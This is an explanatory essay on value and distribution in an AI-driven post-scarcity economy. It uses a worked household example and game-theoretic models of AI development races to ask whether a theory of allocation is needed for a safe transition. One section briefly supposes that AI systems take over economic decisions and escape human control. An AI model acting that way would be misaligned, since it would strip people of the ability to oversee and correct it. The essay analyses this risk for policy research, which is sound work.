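# Value and distribution in a post-scarcity economy, and their part in a safe AI transition

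## What post-scarcity means and what the theory has to do

Post-scarcity is a condition in which the goods that meet ordinary human needs are abundant and almost free, though some other goods stay scarce. In the modern version of the idea, this abundance would come from artificial intelligence. If AI systems and robots come to do most productive work, food, clothing and medical advice could cost very little, but most people would lose the wages they now use to buy them. Some economists, AI researchers and laboratory heads therefore want new economic thinking alongside technical work on AI safety. The most ambitious version is a theory of value and allocation, which would define what counts as economic benefit and set rules for who gets what.

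Much of the discussion assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the cognitive work people do. AGI alone would not bring post-scarcity. *The economics of transformative AI*, a lecture by University of Virginia economist Anton Korinek, puts purely cognitive work at only 10 to 20% of the economy, depending on the measure. Making bread and houses cheap would also require capable robots.

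### Two meanings of "scarce"

In everyday speech, a good is scarce when there is not enough of it for everyone, but economists call a good scarce whenever it has a price above zero, because more use by one person leaves less for others or uses up resources. Even a very cheap good is scarce in this sense, so Korinek prefers the term "material abundance" to "post-scarcity".

Suppose a loaf of bread costs $3, most of which pays farm workers, millers, bakers, drivers and shop staff. If robots take over all their work, the remaining cost is the wheat, the energy and the wear on the machines, say 10 cents a loaf. Competition brings the price down to about 10 cents but no further, because a bakery that charged less would lose money on each loaf. Bread is then no longer scarce in the everyday sense, but it is still scarce in the economist's sense, because what goes into it could have been used for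 something else. A person with no income still cannot buy it.

Steady price falls do not change this. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, once suggested that the price of everything might halve every two years. A $10 item would then still cost about one cent after twenty years. Korinek treats Altman's forecast as a statement about productivity, equivalent to growth of roughly 41% a year, and adds that what matters to people is their income relative to prices. He says people in 1800 would have found it inconceivable that their descendants would be twenty times richer. Many of those descendants today do not feel that they have left scarcity behind.

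Some goods would stay expensive no matter how good robots became. In *Economics in the Age of AI*, a 2026 thought experiment about a fully automated society, Kenta Ikeuchi gives convenient urban land and political influence as examples. Alex Imas argues more generally in *What will be scarce?* that abundance changes which kinds of scarcity matter but does not end scarcity.

### From Keynes to Bookchin

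The best-known forecast of abundance is *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, which the British economist John Maynard Keynes published during the slump of 1930. Keynes observed that living standards had barely moved from antiquity to about 1700 and had since risen roughly fourfold in Europe and the United States, through invention and the compound growth of capital. He expected them to rise another four to eight times in the leading countries within a hundred years, which requires growth of only 1.4 to 2.1% a year. The struggle for subsistence, which he called the economic problem, might then be solved or nearly so, provided there were no important wars and no important growth in population. He also predicted "technological unemployment" along the way, as people found ways to save labour faster than they found new uses for it. He thought this would be temporary and proposed sharing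 out the remaining work in a fifteen-hour week.

One objection is that human wants have no limit. Keynes answered by dividing needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever our neighbours have, and relative ones, which we feel only because satisfying them lifts us above our neighbours. Growth can satisfy absolute needs but not relative ones, because the standard rises with everyone's income. Economists now call something a positional good if people value it for rank or exclusivity, so that its supply cannot grow for everyone.

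Keynes wrote far less about who would receive the new wealth. He expected people to drop many unjust customs for distributing wealth once society no longer needed them to encourage saving and investment. That part of the forecast has held up poorly so far. Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* finds that working hours stopped falling in the 1980s and that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after that.

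Murray Bookchin, the American anarchist who made "post-scarcity" a political term in the 1960s, was mainly concerned with distribution and power. His essays from 1965 and 1967, excerpted in *Father of Social Ecology and Anarcho-Communalism*, begin with a disagreement between nineteenth-century Marxists and anarchists. Both assumed that somebody would have to ration goods and share out toil. Marx gave that task to a transitional state, while the anarchist Peter Kropotkin trusted people's instinct for mutual aid. Bookchin thought automation could make the rationing unnecessary, and that scarcity, which people once had to endure, now "has to be enforced". But he insisted that abundance is only a precondition of freedom, because the same technology gives owners and governments better means of propaganda, detection and force.

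In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism*, Bookchin used "post-scarcity" to mean both material plenty and the free and secure life that plenty makes possible. There is a good reason to prefer a purely material definition. People dispute whether abundance would lead to a free society, and we can't ask that question if the term already includes one.

### Three jobs that wages and prices do

Wages and prices now have three functions. They signal what is worth making and which skills are worth learning, give people income, and give workers leverage over employers and states, which need their work and have to offer something for it.

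A hypothetical household has two adults and a teenager. One adult is a payroll clerk who takes home $3,000 a month, and the other drives a delivery van for $2,500. An AI system then becomes able to run the payroll for $300 a month, and a self-driving van with a loading robot can do the delivery round for $400. Automation elsewhere has also made most of what the family buys much cheaper, though not the flat it rents.

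| Monthly amounts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pay of both adults | $5,500 | $700 |
| Rent | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| Food | $900 | $180 |
| Energy and transport | $600 | $300 |
| Everything else | $1,500 | $150 |
| Total spending | $4,800 | $2,430 |

The family's income falls first. Korinek explains that competition drives a worker's wage towards the cost of a machine that can do the same job, so the two adults can keep their jobs only if they accept $300 and $400 a month. Their cost of living has halved, but their pay has dropped by 87%, so a family that used to save $700 a month is now $1,730 short. Different numbers would give a different result, and without the rent this family would just about manage. But Korinek expects wages to fall faster than energy prices, and food takes a lot of energy to produce.

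In Korinek's account, land was the bottleneck of the economy before the Industrial Revolution, and an extra worker produced little more than that worker ate. Machines then made land less important, but every machine needed people to work with it, and people did not multiply as fast as machines did. Labour became scarce, which made wages high and raised living standards in advanced countries about twentyfold. AI systems and robots can be copied like any other capital, which would end that scarcity.

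Workers lose their leverage for the same reason. Today the driver can refuse to work, and if enough drivers refuse, the shops run out of stock. Governments depend on households too, because they tax pay and need many people to carry out orders. *Extreme power concentration*, a survey of the ways AI could gather power into few hands, gives soldiers as the clearest example. It puts the labour share, the part of total income that goes to workers, at about 55% of GDP. An employer who can run the delivery round for $400 loses almost nothing when the driver walks out. The family can still vote, sue and protest, but it can no longer withhold something that others need. *Alignment is not all you need*, an essay on the problems that would outlast a technical solution, overstates this loss when it concludes that once AI generates all wealth, people have no leverage left to secure good treatment.

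The damage to signalling is less complete. The teenager can now decide what to train for by looking at what clerks and drivers earn, but will lose that guidance once machines set the wage for nearly all work. Producers make what people with money will buy, so the family has less influence on them after its spending falls from $4,800 a month to $700, even though its wants have not changed. Some benefits also do not appear in market prices at all. If the teenager uses a free AI tutor that the parents would have paid $200 a month for, the recorded value of the tutoring is zero.

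Keyun Ruan's *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes how price and benefit can differ in either direction. A digital good in plentiful supply may sell for almost nothing and still do people a great deal of good, while a monopolised input may fetch a high price and leave people worse off. Ruan adds that AI systems can recommend and persuade as well as supply, so they may help create the wants they satisfy. When they do, a purchase is weaker evidence that the buyer has gained.

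Drawing on a 1945 argument by the economist Friedrich Hayek, Ikeuchi holds that even after full automation, markets would still show which resources are scarce and how much people want them. The $1,800 rent does reflect how many people want to live where this family lives. Prices would therefore still track cost and competing demand, but they would be a poor guide to benefit, and a very poor guide to the benefit of people with nothing to spend.

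### Intent alignment and value alignment

AI safety researchers use the word "alignment" for two different aims. One is intent alignment, which an AI system has if it tries to do what its developer or user intends. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) gave the standard account, comparing the system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what the employer wants. Such an assistant is still aligned after mistakenly buying apples for an employer who prefers oranges, because the definition covers motive, not knowledge or skill. It also doesn't address what would be right to want.

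Value alignment is the broader aim of having the system act on values that are good for people in general, whoever runs it. Suppose the owner of the delivery firm tells an AI system to cut costs. A system with intent alignment replaces the driver, and it is working as designed. A system with value alignment would weigh the driver's loss against cheaper deliveries for everybody else, so it needs some view of how much each matters.

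The distinction came up in the discussion under *Alignment is not all you need*, where the essay's author agreed that a system could serve its creators' interests well without being good for the world. Christiano chose the narrow meaning deliberately, because he thought a broader one would include subproblems that are much less urgent and probably call for quite different techniques. People who want a theory of value and allocation before advanced AI arrives are in effect disputing that these subproblems are less urgent.

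### Who is asking for a theory

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* on 14 July 2026 (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). The essay is mostly about testing. It proposes a US standards body, modelled on the American securities industry's self-regulator, that would examine the most capable models before release and could coordinate a slowdown. Near the end, Hassabis writes that even if the technical challenges are solved, people will have to work out what "new economic models" would help everyone thrive in a post-scarcity world, and what values they want to live by. He adds that technologists should not settle such questions alone. He does not propose an economic model or claim that a safe transition depends on having one.

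The day before, a group of economists had released a short statement called "We Must Act Now". Its organisers were Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford, Ajay Agrawal of the University of Toronto, Korinek, and Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do (Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *We Must Act Now*, 2026). Korinek is on leave from Virginia to head a team on the economics of transformative AI at the AI company Anthropic (Buie-Moltz, *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*, 2026). More than 200 people signed at first, including sixteen Nobel laureates. Two days later there were nearly 2,000 signatories, from Paul Krugman on the left to Niall Ferguson on the right (Axios, *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications*, 2026). Signatories from AI laboratories included OpenAI's finance chief Sarah Friar and Google DeepMind's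 chief scientist Jeff Dean (*Top economists, AI leaders warn of rapid economic upheaval*). Hassabis did not sign (The Decoder, *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*).

The four-sentence text says that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, which could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. It lists large-scale job losses among the risks and major gains in living standards among the opportunities. It concludes that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that steer AI towards complementing humans and benefiting society. *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) rightly calls the text neither a policy platform nor a set of predictions. The text does not explain what "benefits society" means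 or say who should own the machines or receive the income. Axios attributed its broad support to wording that was "tight and vague".

The phrase "AI that complements humans" does take a side, since such AI keeps human labour valuable. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate who signed, defended the statement on that ground because he regards the pursuit of AGI as an agenda for displacing people from meaningful work. For him, then, the aim is partly to avoid the world that a post-scarcity theory would be for. John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objected to any steering. He wrote that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing", and he was glad that nobody had steered the steam engine. His objection has force against early regulation, but much less against the early research that the signatories also want.

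Academic economists have begun to divide up that research. *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, by Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, sets out nine "Grand Challenges". Three of them, growth, innovation and the distribution of income, are familiar to economists. The other six go beyond these to cover who holds the power to make decisions, how AI changes economic rivalry between countries, how information spreads, how dangerous the technology is, whether people live well, and how the transition unfolds. Ruan, who comes closest among these authors to asking for a full theory, complains that the existing literature explains how AI may change the production and distribution of output but gives no general answer to the prior question of what should count as value.

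### The questions a theory must answer

A theory meant to guide decisions, unlike a research agenda, has to answer its questions in order, because the answers depend on one another. For example, nobody can say how large a payment the clerk and the driver need without knowing whether their rent will fall.

1. What stays scarce? Bread became cheap for this household and the flat did not.
2. What counts as value? The free tutor adds nothing to recorded sales and a good deal to the teenager's life.
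3. Who earns by default? The two employers save $4,800 a month on pay, and unless someone changes the rules, the saving goes to some mix of shareholders, AI companies and customers.
4. What should people receive? The family might get cash, free housing and care, or income-earning assets of its own.
5. Who pays, once there is little pay left to tax?
6. How should society allocate the goods that stay scarce? Equal cash for everyone does not decide who lives in the flat nearest the park.
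7. What keeps the arrangement in force, when its beneficiaries can no longer strike?
8. Who is included? A similar family may live in a country with no AI companies to tax, and some people would ask whether AI systems themselves have claims.
9. When should people decide? Some choices may be hard to reverse if they wait for advanced AI, and others may turn out badly if they settle them while they know so little.

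## Why aligned AI would leave distribution unsettled

The essay *Alignment is not all you need* argues that a technical solution to alignment would not settle who benefits from AI. If it did, most of these nine questions would matter less. The essay uses "alignment" to mean intent alignment, and how well an intent-aligned system serves people other than its owner depends on who owns it, what the owner asks for, and whether the owner still needs anything from other people.

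### What intent alignment leaves open

We can see which problems would remain by assuming one success at a time. Suppose first that researchers know how to build intent-aligned AI systems. Developers would still need time to apply the method, and the first to deploy advanced AI stands to gain a great deal. A careful developer that slows down may only let a careless one take the lead.

Suppose all developers coordinate and deploy only aligned systems. These systems can invent, research and work better than people in most fields, so whoever controls them controls most of the world's productive capacity. Military and political dominance could follow, and a government can't easily enforce rules against an organisation with far better technology. Publishing the models for anyone to run would not spread the power evenly, because the advantage would pass to whoever had the most computing hardware.

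Even if the leading developer has no wish to dominate, people who lose their jobs will still need an income. The usual answer is a universal basic income (UBI), regular cash that the state pays to everyone. The essay's author finds this incomplete because most proposals do not explain why a state would keep paying people whose work it no longer needs (a worry called the intelligence curse), or why countries with AI companies would support people in countries without them.

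The power and income problems follow almost directly from the definition of intent alignment. A commenter pointed out that if a single group controls the economy through its AI systems, that group decides everyone's income, so the income problem becomes part of the power problem. The two problems are separate if several owners compete and a government can still tax them.

### Could a value-aligned AI settle it?

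The same commenter had first argued, more simply, that an AI aligned with human values would use the economy's resources to benefit humanity, so people would not need to keep economic control. The essay's author accepted that alignment in this broader sense would probably take care of power and income, but answered that using one word for several problems may make them harder to solve.

The household with the payroll clerk and the delivery driver shows why this answer is right. A value-aligned system running both of their employers' firms could leave the $4,800 a month saved on pay with the shareholders who paid for the machines. It could instead lower prices, which might give 4,800 customers a dollar each, or pay the whole sum to the family. People defend each of these options as good for people in general, so telling the system to do what is good for people in general doesn't settle which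 one it should pick. Somebody still has to solve the distribution problem when specifying the system, by supplying a rule or at least a procedure for finding one. People could also leave the problem for later AI to work out, but that decision has its own risks.

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that many people would buy a value-aligned system. Employers generally want workers who serve them, and he expects people who pay for AI to want the same. He predicts that intent-aligned AI will work much like a large increase in wealth for those who have it, and that they will spend this wealth as people spend money now, mostly on ordinary consumption for themselves, their families and their friends. In 2019, the median American household spent only 3.1% of its total expenditure on gifts and charity.

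Barnett does not think this is automatically bad. If everyone is rich, a world where people spend on themselves may be about as good as one where they spend on each other. He worries more about animals, and perhaps AI systems, which have no money to spend. For a theory of allocation, though, whether everyone will be rich is the open question. Suppose the owners of the machines receive the $4,800 saving and give the family 3.1% of it, or $149 a month. The family is then $1,730 short.

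One reader objected that selfish wants may run out once people are vastly richer, which would leave more wealth for other purposes. Barnett replied that people today are far richer than their ancestors without obviously giving away a larger share. Nobody has evidence about how people would behave with that much wealth, but the record so far gives little reason to rely on generosity. Barnett allows that aligned systems may obey the law. If they do, tax and ownership rules could achieve what voluntary giving would not, but people would have to write them.

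### How the division of the gains affects safety

All of this makes distribution a problem for after someone has built safe AI. But distribution may also affect whether the AI is safe, because developers who expect the winner to take everything have a reason to hurry. OpenAI wrote in its charter that it was concerned about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions" (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that a race would also draw money and researchers away from alignment work.

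The best-known model of such a race is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Chance determines each team's capability, and each team chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI then works with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* enmity, but it need not involve hostility. A lab that would receive nothing after a rival's success has an enmity of 1, since losing is as bad for it as a disaster. If it would receive half of what the winner gets, its enmity is 0.5.

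In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose a team trims its safety by a tiny amount. Its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by μ, the top of the range of possible capabilities, and winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing. Against this, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of teams, and in that case it has only added risk. The gain and the loss balance when

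*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*),

or at full safety if that number is above 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams' enmity falls to 0.5, both choose full safety and the risk disappears. Knowledge makes things worse. When every team can see everyone's capability, the risk with two teams is 67% at full enmity and still 42% at half.

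A simpler invented case shows the effect of dividing the prize. A lab is racing one rival for a prize of 100. If it takes care, it has a 40% chance of winning and the race carries a 1% risk of disaster. If it rushes, those figures rise to 60% and 10%. Each choice is worth the chance of no disaster times the lab's expected payout if there is none. When the winner takes everything, rushing is worth more, at 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 = 54, compared with 0.99 × 0.4 × 100 = 39.6 for care. If the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, care is worth slightly more, at 0.99 × (0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 40) = 47.5, compared with 0.9 × (0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 40) = 46.8 for rushing.

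| Winner's and loser's share | Value of care | Value of rushing | Better for the lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 39.6 | 54.0 | Rushing |
| 70 / 30 | 45.5 | 48.6 | Rushing |
| 60 / 40 | 47.5 | 46.8 | Care |
| 50 / 50 | 49.5 | 45.0 | Care |

The example assumes that the rival's behaviour is fixed, that a disaster leaves both labs with nothing, that the lab cares only about its expected share, and that somebody can enforce the split. It also assumes that rushing by this lab raises the risk of disaster whoever wins. If the danger instead came only from the winner's own system, and the rival's system carried a 1% risk, rushing would still be slightly better for the lab under a 60/40 split, by 48.2 to 47.5. Not rushing would be better only if the winner's share fell below about 58%, so a small concession to the loser would not change the lab's choice.

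*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which human participants often took greater risks when a contest was closer to winner-take-all. Those experiments studied contests in general, so they provide some evidence for the direction of the effect but little evidence about its size among AI companies.

### Who has to receive the share

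In the two-lab case, the shared money goes to the losing lab, whereas a theory of allocation is mostly about sharing with the public. Suppose the state taxes 40% of the winner's prize and gives it to households. Being careful is then worth 23.8 to the lab, and rushing is worth 32.4. The tax reduces both values by the same proportion, so rushing is still better.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, worked out when sharing with others does slow a race. A windfall clause is a company's advance promise to donate a large part of any extremely large profits from AI. Bova and colleagues added one to the model of Armstrong and colleagues. The winner gives away a fraction τ of the prize, and a number *d* measures how little the labs value the causes that receive it, from 0 (as much as their own profit) to 1 (not at all). The donation is worth the same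 to a lab whether it wins or loses, so it narrows the gap between the two. It multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τ × *d*).

Two labs with full enmity that can see each other's capability face a 67% risk of disaster. If they pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as their own profit, enmity halves and the risk falls to 42%. At *d* = 0.4 it falls to 49%. If they care nothing for the causes, it stays at 67%.

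Bova and colleagues find that if such a clause takes effect only once all competitors have signed, firms would gain from joining it under many conditions, especially when the race is dangerous. Enforcing the clause is harder, because a winner with powerful enough AI might be able to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

Taxing the prize can also make care the better choice for a lab that would lose something besides the prize in a disaster. Suppose the lab counts a disaster as a loss of 100. Without a tax, care is worth 38.6 and rushing 44. With the 40% tax, care is worth slightly more than rushing, 22.8 compared with 22.4, because the tax reduces the prize but not the loss from a disaster.

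Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, applies this mechanism on a larger scale. In the model, three labs each have a business that they keep if there is no catastrophe, and they compete for an extra prize by arriving early. In the baseline, they race through the most dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and calls the calibration illustrative. If speed had no effect on who won the prize, the chance of catastrophe would be 12%. Halving the prize's share of the industry's value, from 50% to 25%, would lower the chance to about 49%. The labs also race because each ignores most of the danger it creates for the others, and the two causes strengthen each other. If each lab took full account of the danger to the others, the chance of catastrophe would be 33% even with the prize in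 place.

### Does fear of disaster stop the race anyway?

If labs feared a catastrophe enough, they might slow down without any sharing. In the two-lab case, the lab would choose care even with a winner-take-all prize if it counted disaster as a loss of more than 160.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that fear of catastrophe does not deter deployment once a race is under way. Two players each decide whether to deploy AGI first. Both would lose the same amount in a catastrophe, whoever had deployed, so the risk does not affect a player's choice between leading and following. Suppose deployment costs 10, the AI has a 90% chance of being safe, and each player would lose 1,000 in a catastrophe. If the follower gets nothing, a player deploys when a safe AGI would be worth more than 11.1, but deployment benefits the two players together only when it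 would be worth more than 233. Tan shows that sharing the prize can close this gap, but in this example the follower would have to receive about 48% of it, and the required share approaches one half as the catastrophe gets worse.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, come to nearly the opposite conclusion. In their model, two firms can change speed at any time, and the danger depends on how far the more advanced firm has moved ahead of safety research. Both firms race when the danger is low. Once it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium, and self-interested firms hold back even though neither has promised to share anything. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome is possible.

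The models disagree because they give a cautious player different options. In Tan's model, a cautious player can only let the rival deploy at the same moment and with the same risk, so caution doesn't help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leading firm lowers the danger by pausing, and it can speed up again if the rival doesn't follow. Tan's assumptions better fit the last days of a race between enemies, while Fudenberg and Koh's better fit a longer contest between companies that can observe one another. Fudenberg and Koh find restraint harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress. Current events partly fit their model. They note that after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower development of AI capabilities, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. But supporting a slowdown is different from slowing down, and Gan points out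 that the safety accord six companies signed at the White House that month sets no limit on speed.

### The economic alignment problem

The racing models take the prize for winning as given. In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) examine the economy that creates that prize. They work in post-growth economics, a field critical of rich countries' pursuit of GDP growth. They argue that competition, profit and speed drive AI companies, and that an economy that does not serve human wellbeing or the environment is unlikely to produce AI that does. On this view, the growth-driven economy both distributes the gains from AI badly and makes the technology more dangerous.

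O'Neill and colleagues list harms that go well beyond accidents. Cheaper production tends to increase total production, which can cancel the environmental benefit of greater efficiency. Automation may concentrate income and extend to work that people like. They compared 417 occupations and found that the jobs most exposed to automation in 2013 estimates tended to be less satisfying and meaningful, but in 2023 estimates this pattern had weakened or even reversed. Their proposals include turning the main AI laboratories into collectively owned non-profits, governing AI as a global commons, capping resource use, and replacing growth as the economy's goal with having enough.

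Their claim about companies is plausible, and the racing models support it. O'Neill and colleagues also make a much weaker claim, that by developing AGI in a growth-seeking economy, "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". But an economy's goal is not the training objective of the systems built in it. A company can train a model to read X-rays while its shareholders hope for growth. The economy does influence what owners ask their systems to do, as when the delivery firm told its AI to cut costs, and intent alignment does not protect against that.

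Removing the profit motive might not end the race either. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the teams may want to win for any reason. Tan describes a "saviour premium", the extra reason a lab has to go first when it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If a lab thinks its system is 90% likely to be safe and its rival's only 80%, and it counts a catastrophe as a loss of 1,000, going first is worth an additional 100 to it. A non-profit lab could feel this pressure as strongly as a company, and the pressure would grow with its fear of disaster.

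### The opposite ordering

There is also a case for putting alignment first, because every good economic outcome depends on advanced AI being aligned. A basic income, a public investment fund or shared ownership of AI companies works only while people control the economy. As AI systems take over more decisions, the inequality that matters most could be between people and AI systems, and the owners of AI companies could lose control along with everyone else. Nobody could then collect a tax or enforce a citizen's claim to a dividend.

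This dependence is hard to dispute for AI capable enough to take control, but it does not follow that work on distribution should wait. Alignment and distribution can both be planned in advance. AI systems far too weak to take over could still replace clerks and drivers, whose families would need money right away. And if a winner-take-all prize leads laboratories to skip safety work, how the gains are divided also affects whether AI will be aligned.

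### Three meanings of "prerequisite"

The racing models contain counterexamples to the claim that a safe AI transition is impossible without a theory of value and allocation. People may mean this when they call such a theory a prerequisite. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms hold back without sharing anything when the danger is high. In Gan's model, a common limit on research lowers the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 6%, and a single winner still takes the prize. A company with no serious rivals might likewise keep its AI under control and all the income for itself. O'Neill and colleagues come closest to the strict claim when they write that aligning AI with human values means "first aligning our economic system with these values". Elsewhere they make the more modest claim that risks "would likely be much lower" in a post-growth economy. They also cite a forecast, as of April 2026, that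 the first general AI system will arrive in 2032, which would leave very little time to reform the whole economy first.

A second meaning is that settling distribution reduces the risk. The work of Armstrong, Bova, Tan and Gan supports this, but only if the sharing reaches the competitors, goes to something they value, or makes the prize small compared with what they could lose. None of that requires a full theory of value, since a windfall clause needs only a percentage and a list of recipients. A theory could still help by getting rival laboratories to agree on good uses for the money, because in Bova and colleagues' model the pledge does more to prevent disaster the more the laboratories value its recipients.

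"Prerequisite" can also mean that a good outcome separately requires fair distribution, which alignment does not deliver. *Alignment is not all you need* supports this reading, as does Barnett's argument. The post *alignment is not enough* calls alignment "necessary, but not enough for AI to go well". The case for putting alignment first is also compatible with this reading, because it implies that alignment is necessary, not that it is sufficient. This is the best supported of the three meanings. It relies only on the fact that an AI system with intent alignment does what its owner wants and most people will not be its owner, so it needs no model of a race. But it gives no reason to think that neglecting distribution makes people more likely to lose control of AI. It is enough to make the theory a prerequisite if a transition that leaves mass poverty counts as unsafe. Someone who uses "safe"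 only to mean keeping AI under control needs the evidence about racing.

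## Listing what stays scarce

A theory of allocation needs a list of the goods that would stay expensive even if AI systems and robots did nearly all the work. Four questions about a good usually explain why it would or would not become cheap, as bread did for the payroll clerk's household and the flat did not:

1. Can machines make more of it?
2. Is its supply physically fixed?
3. Do people value it for rank or exclusivity?
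4. Do people value it because a person made it or did it?

If machines can make more of a good and the answers to the other three questions are no, its price will eventually fall as the price of bread did. If any of those three answers is yes, part of the price can remain after full automation. It helps to ask the questions about each part of a good separately. A restaurant dinner consists of ingredients, a room in a particular street and the work of a cook and a waiter, and robots would make only some of these cheaper.

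### What machines can reproduce

Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, divides the inputs to production into those that can multiply and those that cannot. An input that cannot multiply holds back growth and becomes relatively expensive. Korinek writes the output of an industrial economy as

Y = A × F(K, L),

where A is the level of technology, K is capital such as machines and buildings, L is human labour, and F describes how the economy combines them. Here capital can multiply and labour cannot. With AGI and capable robots, the formula becomes

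Y = A × F(K, L + M),

where M is the work of AI systems and robots. The plus sign means that machine work can replace human work one for one, so labour as a whole becomes reproducible.

Capital also includes both reproducible and irreproducible kinds. Chips and robots are reproducible, even if they are expensive at first. When Korinek wrote, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips cost around $60,000, partly because few factories could make it, and he was certain the same computing power would cost much less within a few years. Land is irreproducible. Energy and raw materials are in limited supply, but people keep getting better at obtaining them, and nuclear fusion could make energy much more plentiful.

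Korinek adds a kind of scarcity that the four questions miss, which he calls artificial scarcity. Copying a program or a drug formula costs almost nothing, and one person's use leaves no less for others, but copyright and patents let the owner charge for it. A government could end this scarcity by changing the law, though that would weaken the reward for invention. A list of scarce goods should therefore mark the ones that only a law keeps scarce. Planning rules that stop people from building homes have a similar effect.

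### Rank, crowding and exclusivity

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional good" in 1976 and used it more broadly than most people do now. *What is a positional good?* (Tyssedal, 2025) interprets Hirsch's term as covering any scarce good whose supply can barely increase, if at all, without a loss of quality. Nature or history limits the supply of wild landscapes and Old Master paintings. Status symbols are limited because they stop conferring status once everybody owns one. Crowding also limits supply, even when nobody is seeking status, as when too many visitors spoil a little-known holiday spot.

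Hirsch called these goods positional because who gets them usually depends on buyers' positions in the income distribution. If two flats are free in the best street, the two highest bidders move in. Doubling everyone's income would raise the price and leave the same two people in the flats. Hirsch also thought much of this competition was wasteful. When more people take longer degrees to compete for leadership jobs, they spend extra years and money without creating more of those jobs.

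The narrower modern meaning, which leaves out crowding and natural limits, is more useful for sorting. Engineers can ease crowding with a new road and save land with a taller building, but no machine can put everyone in the top tenth. Imas reports experiments showing that people value exclusivity for its own sake. Participants were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product when they learned that a random group of others could not get it. They were anonymous, so they were not showing off.

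### Goods that people want from a person

In a later experiment, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-made print by 21%. Imas concludes that AI involvement makes a thing feel reproducible, however few copies exist. He expects spending to move towards what he calls the relational sector, where a human is part of what the customer buys. This sector includes nursing, teaching, therapy and childcare as well as art. Better robots cannot increase the supply of human nurses for patients who want them.

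This makes human care scarce, because carers have limited hours, but not necessarily valuable. Korinek expects demand for human therapists and childcare workers to weaken, because customers who insist on a person will have to give up more and more quality. Philip Trammell, head of economics at the research group Epoch, objected in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that people also invent new machine-made things to buy. An economist in medieval Mongolia who foresaw automation might have predicted that people would soon have all the horses, yurts and yogurt they wanted and would spend the rest of their money on singers, yet singers still receive a negligible share of spending. Imas admits that the data to settle the matter do not exist, since nobody has measured how much extra people would pay to keep a human in each service. What people will pay for an art print is also weak evidence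 of what they would pay for a night nurse.

### Nine goods sorted

| Good | Can machines make more? | Physically fixed? | Wanted for rank? | Wanted from a person? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Yes | No | Rarely | Rarely |
| Food | Yes | Partly: farmland | Sometimes: rare wine | Sometimes: a chef's cooking |
| Housing | Yes, the building | Yes, the plot | Often, the address | Rarely |
| Land | Hardly | Yes | Often | No |
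| Energy | Mostly | Partly: fuel and sites | No | No |
| Computing power | Yes, with delays | Partly: energy and materials | No | No |
| Minerals | They can extract more | Yes | Sometimes: gold | No |
| Attention | Only an AI's attention | Yes: hours in the day | Often | Often |
| Human care | Only the tasks | Yes: carers' hours | Sometimes | Yes |

Computing power shows that a reproducible good can stay scarce for years. For decades, its price fell so quickly that computing's share of economic output declined even though computers were everywhere, according to *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026). But by 2026, an Nvidia H100 chip cost more to rent than it had three years earlier, even though newer chips existed and the world had far more computing power. Patel attributes the increase to smarter AI models, which make each chip more useful. The price will fall again only if the supply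 of chips grows faster than the number of valuable uses for them.

Human attention is harder to replace. An AI system can read everything a person writes, but people who want other people to listen compete for a limited number of human hours. Wealth does not remove this desire. Imas notes that some very rich people spend much of their time online trying to get other humans to discuss their thoughts.

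### Spending on what does not get cheaper

A list of scarce goods does not show how much they will matter. If bread and software become cheap, people could have money to spare, or they could end up spending all of it on the scarce goods. Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) explains how the second outcome could happen. In manufacturing, labour is only a means to the product, and someone buying an air conditioner does not care how many hours it took to make. In teaching or live music, the labour is practically the product. A half-hour performance of a horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, and audiences would object to any attempt to reduce it.

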